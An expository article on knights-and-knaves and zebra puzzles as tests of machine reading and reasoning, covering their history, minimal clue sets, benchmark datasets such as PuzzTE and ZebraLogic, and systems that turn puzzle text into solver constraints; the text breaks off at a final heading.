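# Knights-and-knaves and zebra puzzles as tests of machine comprehension: what they measure and where they fall short

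## The two kinds of puzzle and the case for using them as tests

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, the reader works out which of several speakers are lying. In a zebra puzzle, or logic grid puzzle, the reader works out which attributes go together, such as who lives in which house and drinks what. People have solved both kinds of logic puzzle for fun for decades. Artificial intelligence researchers use them as tests because each is a short text with one right answer, which the text doesn't state but a program can check. A right answer shows that a machine understood the text only if it couldn't have reached that answer some other way.

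### Rules and origins

A knights-and-knaves puzzle is set on an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. The inhabitants make statements, mostly about one another, and the reader has to work out the type of each. The reader cannot take any statement at face value. If Dave says that Sue is a knave, the reader learns only that Dave and Sue are of different types. Nobody on the island can claim to be a knave, because the claim would be false coming from a knight and true coming from a knave.

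Puzzles about truth-tellers and liars are older than the name "knights and knaves." The philosopher Nelson Goodman published one anonymously in the Boston Post in 1931, with nobles and hunters as the two groups. The American logician Raymond Smullyan introduced knights and knaves in 1978 in *What Is the Name of This Book?*, his first puzzle book. According to Scientific American's *The Entertainer*, he later added insane inhabitants, who hold false beliefs, and others who answer in an unknown language. Several of his books lead up to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. In The New York Times' *Raymond Smullyan, Puzzle-Creating Logician, Dies at 97*, the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse compared the method to tricking a child into eating vegetables.

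Current research uses plainer versions. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses an island with two inhabitants who each make one statement. Some statements are nested combinations of "not", "and", "or" and "if", and heroes and villains sometimes replace knights and knaves. The puzzles in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) have two to eight characters.

A zebra puzzle has a row of houses and a list of attributes, such as the occupant's name, drink and pet. Each attribute has as many values as there are houses, and every value belongs to exactly one house. The clues link values to one another or to positions in the row, and the reader has to work out all the values for each house.

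Zebra puzzles take their name from one that the magazine Life International printed on 17 December 1962. It describes five houses whose owners differ in nationality, house colour, pet, drink and brand of cigarettes, and the solver has to work out who drinks water and who owns the zebra. The clues mention neither water nor a zebra, so the solver has to assume that somebody drinks water and somebody owns a zebra. The following March, the magazine published the solution (the Norwegian drinks water and the Japanese owns the zebra) and the names of several hundred readers who had found it.

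The puzzle's author is unknown. Many retellings say Albert Einstein invented it as a boy, and some credit Lewis Carroll, but no evidence supports either story. Math Lair's *Einstein's Riddle*, a page on a puzzle website, traces the text to sources from the 1960s and 1970s, none of which mentions Einstein. According to the high-IQ society Mensa, the clues also name cigarette brands, including Kools, that did not exist in Carroll's lifetime or Einstein's boyhood.

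### Two examples and the terms for describing them

Szomiu and Groza (2021), in *A Puzzle-Based Dataset for Natural Language Inference*, give a knights-and-knaves puzzle with four speakers. Bart says that Rex and Dave are either both knights or both knaves. Dave says that Sue is a knave, and Rex says that Bart is a knave. Sue says that Rex is a knight and Dave is a knave. The solution is that Rex and Sue are knights, while Bart and Dave are knaves.

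The zebra puzzle comes from Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, a collection of 1,000 such puzzles for testing language models. Three houses stand in a row, with house 1 on the left. The occupants are Arnold, Eric and Peter. One of them drinks milk, one tea and one water, and their hobbies are cooking, gardening and photography. There are six clues:

1. Arnold does not live in house 1.
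2. Eric is the milk drinker.
3. The photographer does not live in house 1.
4. The cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold is the water drinker.
6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2.

The solution fills nine cells:

| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |
| Hobby | gardening | cooking | photography |

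An assignment is one complete way of filling in a puzzle, whether or not it fits the clues. A solution is an assignment that fits every clue and every background rule, such as the rule that no two houses share a drink. The search space is the number of assignments that the background rules alone allow. For the four speakers it is 16, since each has two possible types. For the three houses it is 216, since the values of each of the three attributes can be ordered in six ways (6 × 6 × 6). In general, N houses with M attributes allow (N!)<sup>M</sup> assignments, where N! is the number of ways to order N things. The five houses and five attributes of the 1962 puzzle allow about 25 billion.

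A sentence about a puzzle is entailed if it is true in every solution, contradicted if it is false in every solution, and undetermined if it is true in some solutions and false in others. When a puzzle has exactly one solution, no sentence about the speakers' types or the contents of the grid is undetermined. Removing Sue's statement from the four-speaker puzzle leaves two solutions, one in which Rex and Sue are the knights, as before, and one in which Bart and Sue are. It is still entailed that Sue is a knight and still contradicted that Dave is one, but the types of Bart and Rex are now undetermined. Whether a sentence is undetermined depends on the clues, not on how confused the reader is, and showing that it is undetermined requires two solutions that disagree about it.

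Two kinds of program can work on such puzzles, solvers and language models. A solver takes constraints, which are clues and rules in a formal language, and finds all the solutions or proves that there are none. Dave's remark, as a constraint, becomes "Dave is a knight if and only if Sue is a knave". If the constraints are correct, the solver's result is certain, but it cannot read the puzzle as printed. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. It can read the puzzle as printed and write out an answer, but the answer is not guaranteed to fit the clues. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. Lin and colleagues found that, on their puzzles, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview produced on average about 5,350 tokens (words or parts of words) of hidden working per puzzle, while the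 same company's ordinary model GPT-4o wrote about 540 tokens of reasoning.

Some systems combine a language model with a solver. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate zebra puzzles into constraints, which a solver then solves. A proper zebra puzzle has exactly one solution, so if the solver finds none or several, they treat that as a sign that the translation went wrong.

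### Why researchers chose puzzles

The argument for testing machines with puzzles predates today's language models. In *Solving Logic Puzzles* (2004), Lev, MacCartney and colleagues described a program they were building at Stanford University to turn puzzle texts into logical formulas. They took their puzzles from two American admission exams, the Law School Admission Test and the Graduate Record Examination. In one puzzle, six sculptures go into three rooms of a gallery, under conditions that include keeping sculptures C and E in separate rooms. The candidate has to choose which of several claims may be true.

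Lev and colleagues valued these puzzles mainly because the answers never appear in the text. Question-answering programs of the time could often succeed with superficial methods for extracting information, but those methods achieve little when the answer follows only from several sentences together. To combine the sentences correctly, a program also has to interpret words like "each", "at least" and "may not" exactly, and much of the language processing of 2004 ignored them.

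Researchers also had practical reasons for using these puzzles. Solving them takes only a little world knowledge, mostly about time and space, and each question has one correct option, which makes scoring simple. The exam writers used everyday language, described varied situations, and wrote for people rather than software. Finally, a computer easily solves a puzzle once it is formalised but struggles to translate the text into formulas, so work on the puzzles was work on reading. People, by contrast, read the puzzles easily and struggle with the reasoning.

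Not all of this carries over to the two families here. In both, the text doesn't state the answer. In the three-house puzzle, for example, none of the six clues mentions Peter, tea or gardening, the three values that belong in house 1, so a reader can only reach them by elimination. But the chance of a lucky guess varies widely between puzzles. An island with two inhabitants has four possible assignments, so a blind guess is right one time in four, compared with one time in 216 for the three houses.

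The puzzles do require a little world knowledge. Lev and colleagues themselves pointed out that the gallery puzzle doesn't include the rule that a sculpture can't be in two rooms at once, and that without that rule three options of one question would all be correct. Zebra puzzles written for language models usually include the corresponding rule, but the reader of clue 4 still has to know that no house lies to the right of the last one.

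Everyday language is the feature least preserved in generated puzzles. Lin and colleagues generate their clues from fixed templates with blanks for the values. Szomiu and Groza collected their knights-and-knaves puzzles from a University of Hong Kong page with 382 puzzles, all generated by a program Zachary Ernst wrote. Templates make it easy to produce thousands of puzzles, but handling a dozen sentence patterns is much weaker evidence of reading ability than handling whatever an exam writer wrote.

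The remark about where the difficulty lies was true of a program with a back-end solver. A language model working alone reads and reasons in the same stretch of text, so a wrong answer does not show whether the reading or the reasoning failed.

### PuzzTE and the claim that every clue counts

Szomiu and Groza also considered puzzles interesting candidates for tests of machine comprehension because every piece of information in a good puzzle is necessary. In most texts, a reader can skip a sentence and still answer most questions about the rest. Their reasoning was presumably that a machine that skips or misreads a necessary clue cannot reach the full solution by valid reasoning from what is left, so a right answer would be evidence that it took in the whole text. Szomiu and Groza expected methods based on language understanding to do well on such puzzles and machine learning to have some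 difficulty.

In their dataset, PuzzTE, each question about a puzzle has three possible answers, corresponding to entailed, contradicted and undetermined. Besides knights-and-knaves and zebra puzzles, it contains comparison puzzles, in which the reader ranks people by height from clues such as "Mike is taller than Sally". For each type of puzzle, they wrote grammar rules by hand, which a program used to translate the sentences into first-order logic, a formal language with words for "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". Szomiu and Groza then checked the translations for errors. The program also generated every simple question that the puzzle's vocabulary allows. For the four speakers there are eight, since each of them may be a knight or a knave.

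Two existing programs supplied the answers. Prover9, a theorem prover, searches for a proof that a sentence follows from the puzzle. The sentence is entailed if Prover9 proves it and contradicted if Prover9 proves its negation. Mace4, a model finder, searches for solutions, which logicians call "models" (unrelated to language models). When Mace4 finds some solutions where the sentence is true and others where it is false, the answer is undetermined. To get such cases, Szomiu and Groza removed one or two statements from complete puzzles and called the resulting puzzles ambiguous.

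| Type of puzzle | Complete puzzles | Questions | Ambiguous puzzles | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 50 | 3,056 | 250 | 15,680 |
| Knights and knaves | 300 | 430 | 150 | 940 |
| Zebra | 5 | 650 | 1 | 125 |
| Total | 355 | 4,136 | 401 | 16,745 |

The totals make knights-and-knaves and zebra puzzles look better represented than they are. Comparison puzzles supply about nine in ten of the questions, and all the zebra questions come from six puzzles. One of the figures also looks wrong. Szomiu and Groza count 430 questions for 300 complete knights-and-knaves puzzles, but with at least two speakers per puzzle and two questions per speaker, there should be at least 1,200.

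A more important reservation about the claim itself is that PuzzTE's definition of completeness is too weak to support it. A puzzle is complete in PuzzTE if it has a single solution, which a puzzle with a superfluous clue can also have. The argument requires a minimal clue set, one that leaves exactly one solution and would leave more than one if any clue were missing.

### What a right answer might reflect

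Researchers who work with language models now value the puzzles for a different reason, as a measure of reasoning. Lin and colleagues wanted a test that isolates logical reasoning from subject knowledge, has precisely adjustable difficulty and an objective score, and keeps the risk of memorised answers low. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) makes the bolder claim that the explicit rules and unique solution of knights-and-knaves puzzles allow researchers to "clearly separate true reasoning ability from memorization". Lev and colleagues had valued puzzles because the reasoning was the easy part, so the result would depend on how well a program read the text. The same score cannot be a pure measure of both reading and reasoning.

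To solve the three-house puzzle from its clues, a machine has to read "immediately to the left" correctly, draw the right consequences from it, and keep track of which of the nine cells it has settled and which values are still free. But a machine can also answer a puzzle from memory. The 1962 puzzle has been in print with its solution for more than sixty years, and a language model that has seen the text often enough can reply that the Japanese owns the zebra without using a single clue. A right answer could therefore reflect reading, inference, bookkeeping or memory.

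## Puzzles in which every clue is needed

Szomiu and Groza list as separate properties of good puzzles that every piece of information is necessary and that no unnecessary information is provided. As worded, these are the same property. A puzzle also needs enough information to settle the answer.

### One solution versus no spare clues

A set of clues is minimal if it leaves exactly one solution, but removing any one clue while keeping the background rules leaves more than one. A clue is superfluous if the solution is still unique without it.

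Removing a clue never reduces the number of solutions, because any solution that fits all the clues also fits the remaining ones. If removing two clues together leaves the solution unique, removing either one alone does too. Testing the clues one at a time is therefore enough to show whether every clue is needed.

A puzzle can have a unique solution without having a minimal clue set. In one puzzle with two speakers, A says, "At least one of us is a knave," and B says, "A is a knave." If A were a knave, A's statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So A is a knight, the statement is true, and B is the knave. B's statement fits this solution, since a knave would falsely call a knight a knave, but the solution is the same without it. A's statement is needed, because B's shows only that the two are of different types, which leaves two solutions.

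In Smullyan's *What Is the Name of This Book?*, which introduced knights and knaves, A's statement is a complete puzzle by itself. A few lines earlier, Smullyan criticises an older puzzle for a similar fault. In the older puzzle, a stranger asks A whether he is a knight or a knave but can't make out the answer. B reports that A said he was a knave, and C says that B is lying. Since no inhabitant can claim to be a knave, B must be lying whatever C says, and Smullyan calls C "sort of an appendage". In his own variant, B reports that A said there is one knight among the three. That report could be true if A is a knave and the other two are knights, so the reader needs C's accusation to work out what B is.

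The question in both versions is what B and C are. Even in the older one, only C's remark settles C's type, so Smullyan's complaint is not quite that the remark is superfluous. Neither version settles A's type, so each has a unique answer to its question but no unique solution for all three speakers. Whether a clue is needed can therefore depend on the question as well as on the other clues.

### Deleting one clue at a time

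The puzzle with Bart, Dave, Rex and Sue passes the deletion test. Removing Bart's statement or Rex's leaves three solutions, and removing Dave's or Sue's leaves two. Without Bart's statement, the other three make Dave and Sue different types, and Bart and Rex different types. If Sue is a knight, her claim that Rex is a knight and Dave a knave is true, which gives one solution. If she is a knave, Dave is a knight, so her claim is false whatever Rex is. Rex can then be either type, which gives the other two solutions.

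The six-clue puzzle about Arnold, Eric and Peter also passes, but some of its clues contribute much more to the solution than others. The last column of the table shows how many of the nine cells can still be filled in without each clue, using only the other five.

| Clue removed | Solutions left | Cells still settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Arnold does not live in house 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2. Eric is the milk drinker | 2 | 7 |
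| 3. The photographer does not live in house 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 4. The cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker | 12 | 0 |
| 5. Arnold is the water drinker | 2 | 7 |
| 6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2 | 3 | 2 |

Clue 4 matters most because it alone connects the hobbies to the rest of the grid. Without it, the occupants and their drinks can be arranged in three ways and the hobbies in four, which makes 12 solutions.

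The three-house puzzle has 215 wrong assignments, and each breaks at least one clue. A clue is needed exactly when some wrong assignment breaks that clue and no other. In this puzzle, 17 wrong assignments break only one clue, and 11 of those break clue 4.

### A spare clue in Einstein's riddle

The 1962 zebra puzzle has fourteen clues, apart from the statement that there are five houses, and filling the whole grid requires all of them. For many of the clues, swapping two items in the solution shows this. Without the clue that the Spaniard owns the dog, the dog and the zebra can trade places and every other clue still holds. The same is true of the tea and the water if the clue that the Ukrainian drinks tea is removed.

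Szomiu and Groza's paper, which proposed the argument from necessary clues, illustrates it with a puzzle that has an unnecessary clue. This version asks who owns the fish and has fifteen clues. The last, which has no counterpart in the 1962 text, puts the smoker of Blends next to the water drinker, but the other fourteen are enough to solve the puzzle. They put the Norwegian in house 1 with Dunhill cigars, the horse in house 2, milk in house 3 and coffee in house 4. The Dane drinks tea and the man who smokes Bluemasters drinks beer, so the Norwegian must drink water. That leaves houses 2 and 5 for tea and beer. Beer in house 2 would force the Swede and his dog into the house that already has the horse, so tea is in house 2, and the rest of the grid follows.

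Szomiu and Groza did try removing two of the other clues. They report three solutions without the clue that the man in the centre house drinks milk, and 17 without the clue that the Norwegian lives in the first house. The 17 is correct, but the three should be four. One of the four is the original solution, and another is the same except that the milk and the water are swapped between houses 1 and 3. In the other two, the houses are yellow, blue, green, white and red, in that order, and the cat and the fish are in houses 1 and 3, in either order.

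Dylan Vassberg and J. Vassberg raised the question of spare clues in the title of a 2009 paper, *Is Einstein's Puzzle Over-Specified?*, which Bruun and Smart (2025) cite in *MultiZebraLogic* when introducing their collection of zebra puzzles in nine languages. By the deletion test, the fish version is over-specified and the zebra version is not. Puzzle writers treat minimality as good style, not as a rule. Puzzles Wiki's *Zebra Puzzle*, a page of advice on writing such puzzles, recommends choosing the clues so that "ideally" a solver needs all of them, because spare clues can make a puzzle feel redundant.

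### How programs generate minimal puzzles

A program can enforce minimality where a human writer might overlook a spare clue. The generator that Lin and colleagues wrote works backwards from the answer:

1. It picks the attributes and fills in a grid at random.
2. It lists the true clues about that grid, using every clue type it knows. Some name a house outright ("the tea drinker lives in house 3"), while others link two values or compare their positions.
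3. It takes one clue off the list, and a solver checks whether the remaining clues still have only one solution. If they do, the clue stays off. Otherwise it goes back.
4. It repeats the third step until no clue can go.

The resulting puzzles have 10.4 clues on average. The paper's pseudocode would stop after the first successful removal, but that is probably a slip, because the accompanying text describes the whole loop and the six-clue example passes the deletion test.

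The third step amounts to a search for a minimal unsatisfiable set, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, although the rest can if any one is removed. If the puzzle's known solution is unique, adding a constraint that at least one cell must differ from it leaves no solution. If the clue set is also minimal, removing any clue allows another solution, and removing the added constraint allows the original one again. The enlarged set is therefore a minimal unsatisfiable set, provided that the background rules count as fixed. Programmers use such sets to find out why requirements conflict, and the simplest way to find one is the same loop of deleting and rechecking.

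The order in which the program removes clues affects which clues remain. Suppose that only the names in the three-house puzzle have to be worked out, and that the list contains the clues "Peter lives in house 1", "Arnold lives in house 2" and "Eric lives in house 3". Any two of these are enough, so the program removes whichever it tries first and must then keep the other two. Different orders can also produce minimal sets of different sizes. For example, "Arnold does not live in house 1", "Eric does not live in house 1" and "Eric does not live in house 2" also fix all three names, and none of these three clues can be removed.

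A minimal clue set is therefore not always a smallest one. The same is true of sudoku, where the clues are the digits already printed in the grid. In *The Art of Computer Programming*, Donald Knuth sets one exercise on the smallest set of clues for a given sudoku solution and another on the largest number of clues in a minimal sudoku. Finding a smallest set is much harder than finding a minimal one, because deleting unneeded clues one at a time can lead to a minimal set that is larger than necessary. McGuire (2012) treated finding the smallest possible number of sudoku clues, 17, as a hitting-set problem, in which the goal is a small collection that includes at least one member of each of many given sets. For a zebra puzzle, each given set would contain the clues that one wrong assignment breaks.

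Which clues are removed also affects the reader's task. Lin and colleagues made their program more likely to pick simple clues for removal, such as those that name a house outright. None of the six clues in their example names a house outright, and three only rule one out.

Bruun and Smart's generator starts by adding random clues, keeping each one that changes the number of solutions, until one solution remains. It then tests whether each clue can be left out. According to Bruun and Smart, this procedure favours the more informative clues. Finally, the program mixes in irrelevant clues, so the finished text is not minimal even though the set of real clues is.

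Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, generated puzzles to train and test a pair of linked language models. Their generator also adds clues, of up to 30 types, and then removes those the puzzle doesn't need. After each removal it starts again from the first clue. Restarting takes extra time without changing the result, because a clue that was needed before other clues were removed is still needed afterward.

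### Spare statements on the island

The knights-and-knaves generator in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) guarantees that each puzzle has a unique solution, but not that every statement is needed to reach it. It gives each speaker one random statement, which may combine simpler ones with "and", "or", "not", "if" or "if and only if". It then tries every assignment of knights and knaves and keeps the puzzle if exactly one fits. About 30% of the random puzzles with eight speakers pass. The generator doesn't then check for superfluous statements.

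The five-speaker puzzle that Xie and colleagues use to illustrate their method contains a clue that isn't needed. Isabella says that Alexander is a knight if and only if he is a knave. That can't be true, so she is a knave, but the other clues also show this. Aurora says that David is a knight, so she and David must be the same type. David says that Aurora is a knave and Isabella is a knight. If he were a knight, Aurora would be a knave, and they would be different types. So David and Aurora are both knaves. David's claim is therefore false, and since Aurora is a knave, Isabella can't be a knight. The statements of the remaining speakers, Alexander and Zoey, then show that they are knaves too.

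A puzzle with N speakers starts with 2<sup>N</sup> possible assignments of knight and knave. Some statements say only what type one person is, or whether two people are the same type. When a puzzle combines statements of this kind, each one halves the number of remaining assignments, leaves it unchanged or rules them all out. If N speakers make N such statements and one assignment remains, every statement must have halved the number, so all are needed. Statements with "and" or "or" can rule out more. In a two-person puzzle, if A says "At least one of us is a knave", only one of the four assignments remains, so B's statement is superfluous.

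Deleting redundant statements is an awkward way to repair a puzzle, because every inhabitant is supposed to speak once. But a generator could apply the deletion test to each finished puzzle and discard those that fail. With N speakers, this would take N more searches through the possible assignments, and for eight speakers each search covers only 256.

### What a reader can still skip

Even a minimal clue set guarantees less than the argument for full reading requires, because it makes each clue necessary for the complete solution and not for every question about it. Without Sue's statement, as the previous section noted, the types of Dave and Sue still follow. Dave's type needs only two of the four statements, Bart's and Rex's:

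- If Bart is a knight, Rex is wrong to call him a knave, so Rex is a knave. Bart truthfully puts Dave in the same group as Rex, so Dave is a knave.
- If Bart is a knave, Rex is right about him and is a knight. Bart falsely puts Dave in the same group as Rex, so again Dave is a knave.

Dave's statement then settles Sue's type, so working out hers takes three statements. Only the types of Bart and Rex depend on all four. PuzzTE has separate questions about each speaker, so a machine that ignored Sue's statement could still answer four of the eight questions about this puzzle by valid reasoning.

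In the three-house puzzle, some questions can be answered from either of two sets of clues. Clues 4 and 6 put the milk drinker in house 3, and clue 1 keeps Arnold out of house 1. To place Arnold in house 2, the reader still has to rule out house 3. Clue 2 does that by making Eric the milk drinker, and clue 5 does it by giving Arnold water, so the reader needs one of these two clues but not both.

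Asking for the complete solution closes this gap, but a machine can still guess correctly. If it overlooks clue 2 and otherwise reasons perfectly, it is left with two possible grids and will pick the right one half the time. If it overlooks clue 4, it has one chance in 12. In the puzzle about the fish, without the clue about the Norwegian's house, it has one chance in 17. The number of solutions that remain when a clue is deleted is therefore more informative than the fact that the clue set is minimal, and a test designer could select puzzles in which that number is high for every clue.

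Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one clue. Szomiu and Groza give a height puzzle with three sentences:

1. Mike is taller than Sally, who is shorter than Katy.
2. Ted is taller than Bob but shorter than Sally.
3. Katy is shorter than Mike.

The only order that fits, from tallest to shortest, is Mike, Katy, Sally, Ted, Bob. Removing the first sentence leaves ten possible orders, removing the second leaves 20, and removing the third leaves two, so the puzzle needs every sentence. But one of the five comparisons in those sentences is superfluous. We already know Mike is taller than Sally, because he is taller than Katy and she is taller than Sally. A reader could miss the first half of the first sentence and still get everything right.

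Sue's statement has the same weakness. She says that Rex is a knight and Dave is a knave, but the puzzle would have the same unique solution if she said only that Rex is a knight. By contrast, the word "immediately" in clue 4 of the three-house puzzle is essential. A reader who takes the clue to mean that the cook lives somewhere to the left of the milk drinker will find three solutions, which agree on the names and drinks but on none of the hobbies. To find out which words a right answer depends on, a test designer would have to weaken or remove parts of clues and recount the solutions, since deleting whole sentences cannot show this.

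A puzzle can need every clue without requiring the reader to combine them. Bruun and Smart illustrate their collection with a puzzle about two houses. Apart from two irrelevant clues, the reader learns that the police officer lives to the left of the nurse, that the handball player does not live in house 2, and that the romance reader lives in house 2. All three relevant clues are needed, but the first settles only the jobs, the second only the hobbies and the third only the favourite books, so the reader never has to put two of them together. Such a puzzle can show whether a machine understood each sentence, but it offers little evidence that the machine can connect them. In the three-house puzzle, by contrast, the reader must combine clues 2, 4 and 6 to place Eric.

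## Turning the text into constraints

The deletion test counts the solutions of a set of constraints, so a person or a program first has to interpret the puzzle's sentences and turn them into constraints. One misread sentence can change the solution. Researchers have worked on this translation step for more than twenty years. They can also use it to test reading separately from inference, by having a language model translate the puzzle and a solver do the rest.

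### What the sentences demand

In the gallery puzzle that Lev and colleagues used, six sculptures called C, D, E, F, G and H go into three rooms under four conditions:

1. C and E may not be in the same room.
2. D and G must be in the same room.
3. If E and F are in the same room, no other sculpture may be there.
4. Each room must have at least one sculpture and no more than three.

The original wording of condition 4 begins, "At least one sculpture must be exhibited in each room." The writer means that every room has some sculpture, not necessarily the same one, but read in word order, the sentence could also mean that some particular sculpture is in every room. Linguists call this a question of scope, because the meaning depends on whether "each room" or "at least one sculpture" governs the other. Scope changes the meaning of "Three boys saw three films" but not of "A man saw a woman."

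Plurals cause similar trouble. "Six sculptures are to be exhibited in rooms 1, 2 and 3" means that each sculpture goes in one of the three rooms, not that all six go in every room. If every sculpture must be in "a different room", the reader has to work out that this means different from the other sculptures' rooms. Some sentences also omit words, such as "Brian saw a taller man than Carl", which leaves out "did".

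A single small word can express a whole constraint. "Only C is in room 1" places C and also keeps out the other five sculptures, while "every sculpture except C is in room 1" does nearly the reverse. The words "must" and "may" in a question determine what the program has to test. An option must be true if the conditions entail it, and may be true if it holds in at least one solution.

Most nouns and verbs matter much less. A program can solve most of the gallery puzzle with no information about what a sculpture is, as long as it treats "exhibited" as linking sculptures to rooms.

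Knights-and-knaves puzzles add reported speech. *Natural language understanding for logical games* (Groza and Niţu, 2021) reproduces a puzzle in which Carl claims that Ted would tell you that Alice is a knave. Ted would say this if he were a knight and Alice a knave, or if he were a knave and Alice a knight, so Carl is claiming that Ted and Alice are of different types. In another puzzle, Alice says that "she and Sue are knights", and the program has to work out that "she" is Alice.

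### Rules left unsaid

The gallery puzzle leaves out the rule that a sculpture can be in only one room. Lev and colleagues counted how many arrangements remain with and without this rule.

| Constraints applied | Arrangements left |
|---|---|
| None | 262,144 |
| The four stated conditions | 2,916 |
| The unstated rule that each sculpture is in exactly one room | 729 |
| Both | 78 |

The first figure is 2<sup>18</sup> because each of the 18 sculpture-room pairs may or may not go together. The third is 3<sup>6</sup> because each of the six sculptures can go in any of three rooms. The last is easy to check by hand because D and G can share any of the three rooms, and each choice leaves 26 ways to place the other four sculptures.

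The second figure is less certain, because "the same room" is ambiguous once a sculpture can be in several rooms. If it means that every room must have both D and G or neither, each room has 15 possible combinations, and the total is 3,375. On either count, the unstated rule eliminates more arrangements than the four stated conditions together.

Without the rule, a program makes mistakes no human reader would. One question puts D in room 3 and asks what may be true, and one option puts G in room 2. A person rejects that option because D and G must be in the same room. A program that lacks the rule can put both sculptures in both rooms and so accept it.

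People infer the rule from knowing that a physical object is in one place at a time. Lev and colleagues doubted that existing databases of such knowledge were complete enough, so they planned to use the form of the puzzles instead. Most of the puzzles they had collected can be reduced to constraints on which objects go together, and the missing rules can often be stated as general properties of that matching, such as "each object has exactly one place". A program could find the rule about sculptures, without knowing anything about them, by trying combinations of these general rules until every question had exactly one right answer.

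They also saw a use for the conversational convention that a sentence should normally tell the reader something the earlier sentences don't already entail. If a program's translation makes a clue redundant, the program may have misread something. This check would especially suit puzzles with minimal clue sets, since none of their clues follows from the others.

Their prototype parsed each sentence, built a logical formula from the parts, resolved scope and reference, and passed the result to a theorem prover and a model finder. If a reading led to a contradiction or to more than one right answer, the design called for the program to try the next most likely reading. The scope resolver, trained on 259 sentences, was right about 94% of the time on 46 new ones, compared with 82% for following word order.

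The whole system did much worse. It solved the four questions of the gallery puzzle, except that it couldn't interpret "complete list" in one of them. On a second puzzle, the parser's output was good enough for 60% of the sentences, but the system handled only one sentence from start to finish. The main causes of failure were words such as "only" and "except", omitted words, phrases such as "complete list", and unstated rules of kinds the program didn't cover.

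### Hand-built and trained translators

Later systems made more progress by attempting an easier task. In *Solving puzzles described in English by automated translation to answer set programming* (2011), Baral and Dzifcak trained a program to translate clues into answer set programming, a language for stating rules from which a solver computes the consistent results. The clues had to be in simplified English, so the researchers simplified them first.

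Mitra and Baral (2015), in *Learning to Automatically Solve Logic Grid Puzzles*, removed that step. Their system, Logicia, took the clues as printed, along with a list of the puzzle's categories and their members. Mitra and Baral wrote the background rules by hand. Logicia learned from 50 puzzles to recognise which words in a clue referred to which category and how the clue related them. It then solved 71 of 100 new puzzles.

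One of their clues, "Hannah paid more than Teri's client", compares two prices without mentioning a price, so the reader has to infer from "paid" what is being compared. Logicia had no real method for making this inference. If a puzzle had only one category of numbers, it applied the comparison to that category. It also lacked the relations needed to represent some other clues, such as one in which a writer's first name has more letters than a tennis star's.

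On the 50 test puzzles with detailed annotations, Logicia identified 365 of 450 relations correctly and solved 37 puzzles. It probably solved some of them despite getting part of a clue wrong. Otherwise, all 85 errors would have been in the 13 unsolved puzzles, and Logicia would have got nearly three-quarters of the relations there wrong, assuming those puzzles were of average length. This suggests that a solver doesn't always need to understand every clue correctly, contrary to what Mitra and Baral write.

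Jabrayilzade and Tekir (2020), in *LGPSolver*, reached 100% on 168 puzzles, including the 100 that Logicia had been tested on. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort each clue into one of five types: identity, either-or, all different, two pairs in unknown order, and comparison. Fixed rules then turned the clue into a constraint. The classifier distinguished "Jed Jarvis is the teacher" from "Ed Ewing finished before the teacher", which simpler methods confused. The perfect score partly reflects the narrow material, since every clue fitted one of the five types and the system was given the categories.

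For knights and knaves, Groza and Niţu wrote a grammar by hand after studying 43 of the 382 puzzles on the University of Hong Kong page. The grammar could parse 331 of the other 339. Off-the-shelf tools then identified the speakers' names and replaced pronouns with names, and the model finder Mace4 computed the solution. The system solved 309 of the 382 puzzles, or 80.89%, a figure that includes the 43 used to build the grammar.

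All 73 failures happened before any inference began. The grammar failed on 8 puzzles, name recognition on 40 and pronoun resolution on 30, with five puzzles failing on both names and pronouns. The software did not always recognise "Peggy" or "Bozo" as a name, and it sometimes took "Ted and Bob" for one person. Accuracy fell from 88% with two speakers to 72% with nine. This decline came entirely from reading errors, since larger puzzles have more text to misread, although a lower score on larger puzzles usually suggests a problem with reasoning.

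### Language models as translators

With large language models, researchers no longer had to write a grammar or train a classifier for each family of puzzles. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs*, Ishay, Yang and Lee (2023) had GPT-3 and GPT-4 list a puzzle's objects, define the relations and write the rules, giving them two worked examples for most steps. Most of the models' errors were easy for a person to correct.

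*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) tested this division of labour on several kinds of problem. On 300 generated puzzles about putting objects in order, GPT-4 answered 75.25% correctly when it reasoned step by step, and 87.63% when it translated the puzzles for a solver to work out. All its translations ran. On 231 questions from the Law School Admission Test, the kind of human-written puzzle that Lev and colleagues had worked on, only 32.6% of its translations ran, and 60% of those gave the right answer.

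Pan and colleagues also sent the solver's error messages back to the model, which raised the share of executable admission-test translations to 39.8%. This feedback helps correct faulty grammar but not misreadings of the text. In one case, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and produced a constraint that was valid but wrong.

In *Logic.py*, Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral (2025) applied the method to the 1,000 puzzles of Lin and colleagues. They designed a small programming language in which a single word expresses a rule such as "no two houses share a drink". Meta's Llama 3.1 70B first described the form of a solution, then wrote a function that checked a proposed solution against each clue. A solver searched for a solution that passed. The model solved 91.4% of the puzzles with the solver, up from 24.9% without it.

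When the constraints contradicted each other, the program started over. It could have checked for a second solution, but Kesseli and colleagues left out that check, and they never told the model that each puzzle has exactly one solution.

A weak model that translates puzzles for a solver can beat a strong model that reasons alone. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) compared CodeLlama 13B, a small coding model, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same collection. With a solver, CodeLlama did better on all but one of the harder puzzle sizes.

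The formal language matters too. In *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025), the larger Llama 3.3 70B often wrote programs that contained errors or had no solution until the researchers trained it on the task. For the complete system, grid size mattered more than how difficult people found the puzzle.

### NeuralExactCover step by step

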